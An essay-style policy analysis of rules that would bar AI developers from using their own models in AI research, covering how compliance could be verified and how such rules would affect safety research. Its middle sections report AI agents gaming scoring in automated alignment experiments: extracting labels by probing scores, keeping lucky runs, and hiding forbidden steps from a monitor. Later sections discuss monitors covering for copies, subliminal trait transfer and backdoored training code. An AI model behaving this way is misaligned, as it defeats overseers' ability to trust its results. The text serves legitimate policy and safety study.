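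Gyges wrote in September, before the six evaluators started, but the objection about authority still applies. If a company can end an inspection when it dislikes the results, the inspector has a reason to be gentle. Congress could fix this by giving evaluators a legal right of access, as Amodei later proposed in the outline that Lifland supports. Kwon and Casper note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at nuclear plants, where they can see monitoring data in real time.

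Even with legal authority, six people couldn't follow thousands of employees and many more agents. They could review a sample of sessions, question staff and investigate tips. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. There are few repeatable tests for an anti-dogfooding rule, because compliance depends so much on the purpose of each use.

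One evaluator can work with several rivals at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR was assessing a different matter, the risk that agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes, but the same access would be useful under the cross-use version. If Anthropic said its researchers had switched to an OpenAI model, METR could compare Anthropic's records with OpenAI's, provided both companies allowed it.

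#### Who checks Anthropic's 14-day trial

Amodei names nobody to check the trial in the passage announcing it, which Häggström quotes. The job would fit the role he gave embedded evaluators in September, which includes verifying that a company keeps its commitments. The six METR staff are therefore the obvious people to do it, but the announcement of their access doesn't assign it to them either. Of the OpenAI assessors, only METR also has a role at Anthropic.

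The trial would be a useful test of how well evaluators can judge what each use of a model was for. A full bar would require the same judgment, but the trial requires it for only two weeks at a time. METR could classify a sample of sessions from those weeks by hand and publish how often it disagreed with Anthropic, which would give lawmakers some idea of whether the distinction works in practice. The first proper occasion for the trial may not come for some time, because Anthropic has postponed the main training run for its next model.

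### Whistleblowers

If a company secretly kept using its own model for research, many of its researchers would know. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how companies divide their computing power, if the government was willing to impose harsh penalties. Penalties need to be harsh because no method will catch every breach. If a company expects to gain $1 billion by cheating and has a one in five chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $5 billion for cheating to lose money on average. Kwon and Casper mention fines in proportion to revenue, limits on releasing products until the company complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what their internal systems do.

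Whistleblowers are much better at exposing an obvious breach than a doubtful one. An engineer told to use Claude under another name would know something was wrong, but one who used it to speed up a software routine used for both customer service and training might never think about the rule. Kwon and Casper point out that an insider has to recognise a problem, understand why it matters legally and risk their career to report it. Many employees also own shares in their company, which gives them another reason to keep quiet.

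Existing whistleblower protections may not cover the people who would know most about a violation. California's SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous reporting channel and to report back monthly on what they have done about a complaint. A researcher who trains models but has no safety duties could fall outside this group. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, has no such protection. IFP recommends that Congress include whistleblower protection in a law on transparency about automated AI research.

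### What software and hardware can prove

Technical proofs would reduce the need to trust the company or its staff. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that can sign a statement identifying the exact program and model it is running. An inspector who trusts the chip's manufacturer can check the signature and compare the model's hash with a list, without seeing the weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show mathematically that a certain output came from a certain model while keeping the model secret. This doesn't require trust in a chipmaker, but producing the proof takes much more computing than running the model, so it suits occasional checks better than checking everything a company does.

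If every computer in the research department had to produce a signed statement, the inspector could use these tools to confirm reliably that none of them was running the developer's own model. But the tools can't check computers the company hasn't declared, or establish why somebody ran a model. Even with perfect proof that Claude wrote a particular program, the inspector wouldn't know whether the program was for billing or for training.

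A network tap, which records traffic on the cables between machines, could help find undeclared activity. Training keeps thousands of chips exchanging large amounts of data, while answering customers' requests produces a different traffic pattern. But an engineer's request to Claude for help with training code looks like any other request unless the inspector reads it. The AI Futures Project warns that careless use of network taps could expose customers' private data.

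The group thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough for rules inside one country, and that technical proofs would make them more robust. A company should find it hard to defeat software proofs without tampering with its own machines, and the group considers such tampering unlikely. Much of the equipment still has to be built and tested. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry that would develop verification tools, set up hardware to test them on and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre.

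Under the cross-use version, inspectors could gather evidence at much lower cost from the bills that developers send each other. If Anthropic's researchers had replaced Claude with an OpenAI model, Anthropic's purchases from OpenAI should roughly match the researchers' earlier use of Claude. If Anthropic bought very little and its research hardly slowed, an inspector would have good reason to look further. This check would fail if the company used open-weight models, which it can run on its own chips without paying their developers.

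### The burden compared with that of other rules

A duty to serve a model to rivals is easier to check, because the rivals know whether they have access and how well the model performs. A weakened version is harder to detect. Suppose the internal model solves 60% of a set of AI research tasks and the version that rivals receive solves 50%. An inspector would need to run about 400 tasks on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The tasks would have to be in AI research. The limits on Fable affected only about 0.03% of traffic, so 10,000 ordinary requests would have triggered them about three times. The inspector would also have to use accounts the seller couldn't recognise, or the seller could give the inspector the full model and everyone else the weakened one. Even then, the inspector would need access to the company to find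 out whether it was keeping a still better model to itself.

Auditors could check an age limit using only each model's training date and a log of its use. The developer would establish the date by depositing a hash of the model when training finished, and auditors would check the log for any use within the company over the next nine months. But this works only if staff are barred from using new models for any purpose. The AI Futures Project would let staff use them for work other than AI research, so auditors under its proposal would still have to decide which sessions counted as AI research.

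Lawmakers could simplify a full bar in the same way by forbidding a developer to use its own models internally for anything except training and testing them. Inspectors would no longer have to ask what an engineer was working on, but even an engineer fixing the billing system would have to use another company's model. That inconvenience would be permanent, whereas under an age limit the company could use its own model again after nine months. To spare ordinary business work under a full bar, lawmakers would have to accept permanent inspections of the purpose of each use.

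### What the law already covers

No law yet forbids developers to use their own models in their research, but some laws touch on internal use. Whether the European Union's AI Act covers such use is unsettled, and Pistillo (2026) sets out arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's "own use". That wording appears to include a coding agent that only the developer's staff can use. But the Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing done before a system is put on the market or into service.

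Kwon and Casper think that the research exemption should not protect a developer that uses AI to speed up work on its commercial models, because that is product development. They also argue that the exemption for earlier research and testing doesn't protect a developer that has begun to rely on the system. Their reading draws on earlier work by Pistillo, so the two publications don't support it independently, and a court might disagree with it. The location of use may also matter, because Kwon and Casper apply their reading to internal use in the EU, and the leading American developers do much of their research in the United States.

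Even if the Act applies, regulators might learn little from it about internal models. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers should assess serious risks throughout a model's life, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of such risks. But developers must provide detailed reports on a model's abilities only when they place it on the market. If a model stays inside the company, regulators would mainly see reports of serious incidents and a general description of the company's safety procedures.

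SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must review those assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", so a company could argue that a hundred researchers using a model every day isn't extensive use. Developers also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments every quarter. Kwon and Casper note that the state receives only these summaries and can't independently verify them, and that each company decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose.

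An anti-dogfooding law could build on these duties. The quarterly summaries could list internal models, their hashes, the teams with access and how much each team used them. New York's RAISE Act already requires large developers to register with the state and renew every two years, which at least identifies the companies an inspector should visit. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights. Those materials would be enough to investigate many of the hard cases. But the bill bans deployment without compliance only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so a company could keep a model in-house for years without triggering the ban.

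### Checking across borders

Governments would be harder to inspect than companies. A company that wanted to defeat a software proof would have to tamper with chips in its own data centres, where its staff or the police could discover it. A government could order the tampering, interfere with chips before they were delivered, or run a secret data centre. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks an international agreement would need stronger hardware checks, such as network taps, and early limits on unmonitored computing power. It says that if governments wanted a slowdown before such equipment was ready, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time.

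The United States and China would also have to agree on the inspectors. The US government can choose auditors for American companies by itself, but China would be unlikely to accept METR as the sole judge of whether Anthropic was complying, and the United States would not accept a Chinese agency inside Anthropic without strict limits. Inspectors checking a full bar would need to see what researchers asked their models to do. Those records contain failed experiments, training methods and plans for the next model. An inspector with enough expertise to distinguish work on billing software from work on model training could also pass these secrets to a competitor.

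The AI Futures Project is willing to accept leaks of this kind as part of an international deal, because open research is easier to verify and reduces the incentive to race. A government that still hoped to win the race would not accept them. It could more easily accept a cap on computing power, because foreign inspectors can count chips and measure their activity without reading code.

Governments have taken only small steps so far. In November Amodei praised the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It could carry a warning that an agent had escaped, but it would not verify what either country's developers were doing with their models. IFP wants the existing talks between the two countries to prepare verification measures, and wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign AI computing without the other side's help. Satellites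 and purchase records might reveal a large undeclared data centre, but they could not show whether the researchers inside it were using their own model or somebody else's.

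## What would the rule do to safety research?

Safety researchers at an AI company use its models too. A full bar would cover their work if the law defined AI R&D to include safety research, as Chan and colleagues do. *The Checklist*, an older essay from inside Anthropic, says the company's safety work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology". Researchers who want to know whether Claude lies have to study Claude, but those who need a capable agent to run a hundred experiments quickly might be able to use another company's model.

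### Research on the model itself

Before a release, developers test a new model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. They can't test a rival's model instead, because Anthropic can't learn whether Claude is honest by testing GPT. Many of these tests also require access that customers don't get. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic included alignment tests based on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal activity produces its answers. For Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If a model refuses to run a propaganda campaign, testers can't tell how well it could run one. The helpful-only version was well short of being able to run one by itself.

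Training a model to behave well requires the model too. Anthropic had agents work on reducing sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and reports that 98% of the methods they proposed trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. To get cleaner examples, the agents adjusted the model's internal activity while it wrote them, which a customer of a paid service can't do. A full bar needs an exemption for a model's part in its own training, and that exemption would therefore have to cover safety training too.

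A drafter could fairly easily permit developers to test their own models, since a model that answers test questions isn't speeding up anyone's research. A model that helps with the testing is harder to exempt. If the current Claude writes ten thousand test scenarios for the next Claude and grades the answers, it is doing research work, and under the cross-use version another company's model would have to do it instead. That might improve the testing, because a grader from the same family could share the new model's blind spots. But the other company could then see how a competitor's unreleased model performs on tests of dangerous abilities.

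Researchers can study some general questions on small open-weight models, as all the projects in Anthropic's fellowship programme do. The rule would still let them study those models. But someone eventually has to check the findings on the model the company plans to use, because the findings don't always apply to it.

### Models that do the research

The best-known evidence that AI can speed up safety research is an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents scored 97% and two human researchers scored 23%. These figures are the share of a gap that each group closed, though IFP calls them performance improvements.

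Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A small model labels training examples, sometimes wrongly, and a larger model learns from those labels. The score is the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

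Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the answers right, and the strong model would get 80% right after training on correct labels. A score of 0.23 then means 64.6% right, and 0.97 means 79.4%.

The main task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the task for five days.

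The comparison favors the agents more than it appears to. The two researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that some agents cheated. Some learned the correct label for a question by changing their answer and checking whether the score went up. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks, but Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

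The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They tried only one idea, and they suspect their way of drawing out Sonnet's judgments was too crude. The study is good evidence that agents can search quickly for a method when a program can score the result, but it gives much less evidence about whether they can make a frontier model safer.

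#### Newer results

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, addressed that question more directly. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that have public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards). For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to retrain a small open-weight model. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one chip. The experimenters kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

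For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method improved the model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents could see only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise, so a good result depended on people having built several sound tests of the same fault.

Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years in the field, also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, though, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people got only one. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They propose that people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then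 refine those methods. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

In a further trial, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, a more capable model, taken before most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours. The best method used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. These results cover only the ten measured behaviours, and Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks.

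A full bar without an exemption would forbid that trial, because one Claude was improving another. It would also prohibit Anthropic from using Claude agents in the experiments on open-weight models, if those experiments counted as AI research.

#### Whether a rival's agent would do

A rival's agent would probably be good enough for this kind of work. The agents read papers, wrote training code and reacted to scores, none of which requires Claude. Chen and colleagues also barred them from training the target model on text written by the agent or by any frontier model. A company that kept this restriction could use a rival's agent without distilling it, but would still need a waiver of the ban on building competing models.

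The agents also didn't have to be the newest models. Opus 4.6 did the weak-to-strong study, and Sonnet 5 was weaker than the model it worked on. Anthropic published the weak-to-strong study on 14 April 2026, so even under a nine-month age limit, it could repeat the work with Opus 4.6 by mid-January 2027 at the latest.

The trial on Opus 4.8 would be more awkward to hand over to a rival's model. Anthropic could keep the checkpoint on its own computers, but the rival's servers would receive the training code and ongoing details of the flaws in an unreleased model. Many companies would rather use a weaker open-weight agent or do the work by hand.

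Whether slower safety research makes AI more dangerous also depends on how much the rule slows capabilities research. Anthropic notes that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves "fuzzier" problems, where nobody has a reliable way to score results. Suppose AI can therefore help with only half of safety work but 80% of capabilities work, and that the company's own model does its share four times as fast as a person. By Amdahl's law, the model makes safety work 1.6 times as fast overall and capabilities work 2.5 times as fast. If the rule leaves the company with a rival's model that is only three times as fast as a person, those figures fall to 1.5 and about 2.1, so safety work slows by about 6% and capabilities work by about 14%.

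Those numbers are invented, and the result would reverse if agents helped more with safety than with capability. But going by Anthropic's own description of the two kinds of research, the rule should slow capability work more than safety work. People would also have more calendar time to think about the fuzzy problems. Anthropic would reply that automation is how safety research keeps up, and that a company that obeyed the rule while foreign developers didn't would fall behind on both safety and capability.

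There is another reason not to count every hour of automated safety research that the rule prevents as a loss. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that because important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise, even honest agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people notice. The company would then release an unsafe model believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues accept that automated research can be dangerous where human judgment has to catch the mistakes, and chose tasks with fixed benchmarks partly for that reason. So agents have proved useful on the kind of work that a rival's agent could most easily do.

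### Models that watch other models

Chen's experiment also needed models to monitor the agents. One copy of Opus 4.8 read each agent's code before it ran, and another monitor compared the code with the agent's written description. Opus 4.8 also read 1,601 records of the agents' work and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others had built training data to imitate the benchmark, or concealed a forbidden step from the reviewer.

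Under a strict reading of a full bar, Anthropic could not use Claude as such a monitor. A developer might argue that the rule doesn't cover the monitor because it slows research down. But it replaces human reviewers who would take far longer, so research moves faster than it would with them.

A developer could use a rival's model as its monitor, but a monitor needs access to nearly everything, including failed experiments, so this would expose more than buying a coding assistant for one team. An open-weight monitor would keep the records inside the company, though a weaker monitor would presumably miss more.

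It would be better to exempt monitoring from the rule. Under the cross-use version, Claude might then monitor an OpenAI agent doing Anthropic's research. In Chen's study, the monitor was the same model as the agents, which would be a serious weakness if a model were ever inclined to cover for its copies. A monitor from another company would have less reason to cover for the agents.

Under that arrangement, the buyer's monitor would lose its best evidence if the seller showed customers only a summary of the agent's reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it found most of the cheating because Opus 4.8's "misbehavior attempts still tend to appear in its reasoning". The exemption could also let a monitor help with the research by explaining how to fix the code it rejects. An inspector might therefore allow it only to approve or reject code and choose a reason from a fixed list.

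### An exemption for safety work

An exemption for monitoring is narrow, but one for safety research in general could allow much of what the rule is meant to bar, because a lot of that research also makes models more capable. Two of Chen's ten behaviours, hallucination and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored), are also faults that customers complain about. A model that stops inventing facts and faking test results is both safer and better at programming.

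The weak-to-strong study is a clearer case of dual-use research. Anthropic hopes that better methods of this kind could train agents to judge research tasks that no program can score, such as planning a project. That would help with safety, but it would also give models an ability that sceptics like Salvaggio say they lack and need in order to run AI research by themselves. Even the software that organises Chen's agents is dual-use, because it searches for training methods that raise benchmark scores, and a company could replace the safety benchmarks with coding ones.

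Amodei's proposed waiting period seems to allow safety work, since it would only bar using a new model "to enhance the capabilities" of future frontier models, in the wording Lifland quotes. It leaves unclear how to treat work that advances both safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, and thinks a regulator would find them very difficult to separate because the company knows so much more about the work.

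#### No exemption, or approval case by case

The simplest rule would exempt only running a model to train or test it, so inspectors would never have to decide whether a project was really about safety. If rivals supplied good agents, the loss would be modest for work like Chen's. If they didn't, safety teams would be left with open-weight models, even when their own company might have a much better model that they couldn't use for research.

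The rule would also work against pacing as IFP describes it, in which companies would move people and chips away from the riskiest automated research and towards selling AI, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. The people who moved to safety research would get less done if the law took away their best tools.

Case-by-case approval would let a regulator allow the projects that add the most to safety relative to capability, but agents can run too many experiments for officials to review each one. An official who spent one hour on each of Chen's 1,601 records would need about 40 working weeks, while each team of agents had at most two days. The regulator would therefore have to approve whole projects before anyone knew what the agents would find.

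A regulator could add a test afterwards. Chen's evaluator rejected a method if the retrained model did clearly worse in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The regulator could apply the opposite test and forbid the company to keep a method that made the model clearly better at them. But this test would miss a discovery that improved some other ability or sped up later research. It might also reject a good cure for hallucination because the cure improved the tested abilities too.

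#### Safety research in public

The AI Futures Project's proposal, inspired by Evan Hubinger, relies on publication instead of judging what the research is for. A developer would have to spend a minimum share of its computing power on safety research done in the open, or donate that computing power to outside safety nonprofits. If a company used this share to look for a cheaper way to train models, it would pay for the whole search and then have to share the result with all its competitors, so it would do better to spend the computing power on safety. Readers of the published work could also spot a flagrant abuse.

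The group's minimum share would begin at around 5%, low enough that the company could use all of it for capabilities without doing great harm. By default the company would publish all its results and code, except code approved in advance for secrecy, such as code that revealed a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any advance in capabilities was published. Once the system seemed to be producing mostly safety research, the minimum would rise to about 25%.

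If the company has to publish everything, it will reveal its methods. To avoid that, it may keep its best training code out of safety experiments and run the experiments with older or simpler code. The results are then less relevant to its real models, and the failed transfer to Sonnet 4 shows how much that can matter. If auditors allow more secrecy, the experiments can be more realistic, but the company has more room to hide research that benefits only itself. Some safety findings are also dangerous to publish, such as a jailbreak that still works.

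The group expects safety research to advance capabilities even when it is published. In its projections, spending 25% of computing power on published safety research advances capabilities as much as spending another 5% on them directly. The same scenario leaves only 5% for capabilities research, so this side effect would double the effective amount.

The incentive may also be weaker than it looks for the largest developers. A discovery that is useful only to someone with 100,000 chips does little for smaller rivals. One that depends on Claude's secret architecture would help Anthropic more than anyone else who read about it.

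The group designed this mainly to go with limits on computing power, but it also suggests combining it with limits on the models used for research. Developers would have to publish the output from a required share of their chips and could not do AI safety R&D on the rest. If this were adapted to a full bar, a developer could use its own model as a safety researcher only on chips whose output it published. An inspector would check where the work ran and whether the results were published, which is easier than judging the work's purpose. The rule would still need a separate allowance for private tests of unreleased models.

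The AI Futures Project considers one alternative competitive. Auditors would verify that a private share of computing power went to safety research, estimate how much the company would gain from using any capability insights in its frontier models, and adjust the required minimum accordingly. The research could then use the company's real code without leaking it. But the auditors would again have to estimate something the company understands better than they do.

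For work like Chen's, publication looks better than a blanket exemption or a ban, because the models under study were already public and Anthropic released the agents' software anyway. Publication suits research on a company's newest model much less well. The group recommends a pilot with a minimum of 5% to 20%, partly because nobody has yet worked out exactly what companies would have to publish.

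### What safety research might gain

Under the cross-use version, each developer's staff would work all day with another developer's model. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when they evaluated each other's models. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, hoped that such comparisons would become a regular part of the safety reports published with new models. A formal evaluation lasts a few weeks, but thousands of engineers who depended on a rival's agent for months might notice faults that appear only in long, messy tasks.

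Rivals who used the model as customers could observe its behaviour, but they couldn't examine its internal activity or test a helpful-only version. They could report that an agent had deleted a file and lied about it, but not find out why. The benefit of their testing would also depend on what sellers permit. If public models refused frontier AI research, as Patel would allow, they would probably refuse much safety research too, because the two look similar. A law that relied on rivals to find faults would have to let them use the model for this work and publish what they found.

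#### The model's influence on its successor

The cross-use version should also reduce a model's opportunity to shape the next model from the same company. Automated alignment research makes this more urgent. When Sonnet 5 worked on the early Opus 4.8, it chose how to train the character of a more capable Claude. If agents with bad goals ever did such work, they would be very well placed to influence the next model. IFP warns that putting a model with harmful tendencies in full charge of developing its successors could make a loss of control worse.

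Traits might pass from one model to another through subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. A researcher tells one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and asks it to continue sequences of numbers. A second model, the student, trains on the numbers, which contain no reference to cats. Afterwards the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, or answers with "Purrfect!" The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in an open-weight Qwen model, when the teacher and student were trained from the same base model.

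If a model can pass a liking for cats to another model through a list of numbers, perhaps it can pass on a harmful goal the same way, and a company that filtered its training data for suspicious text would find nothing. The effect depends on the two models sharing a base. This appears to favour the cross-use version of the rule, because a rival's model has a different base.

Later work supports that part. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher with a different base model. It used two open-weight models, OLMo and Qwen, each as teacher to the other, and found no transfer. Qwen named the tiger in 8.4% of its answers before training and in 2.6% after training on numbers from an OLMo that preferred tigers. The rate fell from 10.1% to 5.2% for dogs and from 2.0% to 1.2% for cats. The experiment covered three harmless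 traits and two fairly small models, so it can't rule out transfer between much larger ones.

Models with the same base can pass on more than the single preference in the cat example. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, with teachers that wrote numbers, random tokens, chemical symbols, mathematical reasoning or Python code. The students often picked up related preferences as well, and a related preference often grew more in the students than the one the teacher held. A developer that tested a new model only for the old one's known fault could therefore miss what had passed on. The study covered several model families but did not test whether traits pass from one family to another.

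The effect also may not matter in full-scale training. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. If the effect depends on LoRA, it may not be dangerous when a company trains all of a model's weights.

None of these papers discusses a ban on developers using their own models, so applying their findings to one is an inference, and a limited one. Two models from the same company don't necessarily share a base. If Anthropic trains a new Claude from scratch, the old and new Claudes might be unable to pass traits to each other subliminally, as OLMo and Qwen were. The rule would block this channel mainly when a company builds several models on one base, or uses one version of a model to produce data for the next. If two companies started from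 the same open-weight model, their models would share a base, and swapping models would not protect them.

An agent built on a different base model from its successor can still influence it in the more obvious ways. It can put a backdoor in the training code, and a model of any family can learn from text that openly teaches bad behaviour. Chen's restrictions address some of these risks, whoever made the agent. They keep the agent's own text out of the training data, have a monitor read its code, and test the result on a benchmark the agent has never seen. A developer could take the same precautions with its own models today, and would need them just as much with a rival's.
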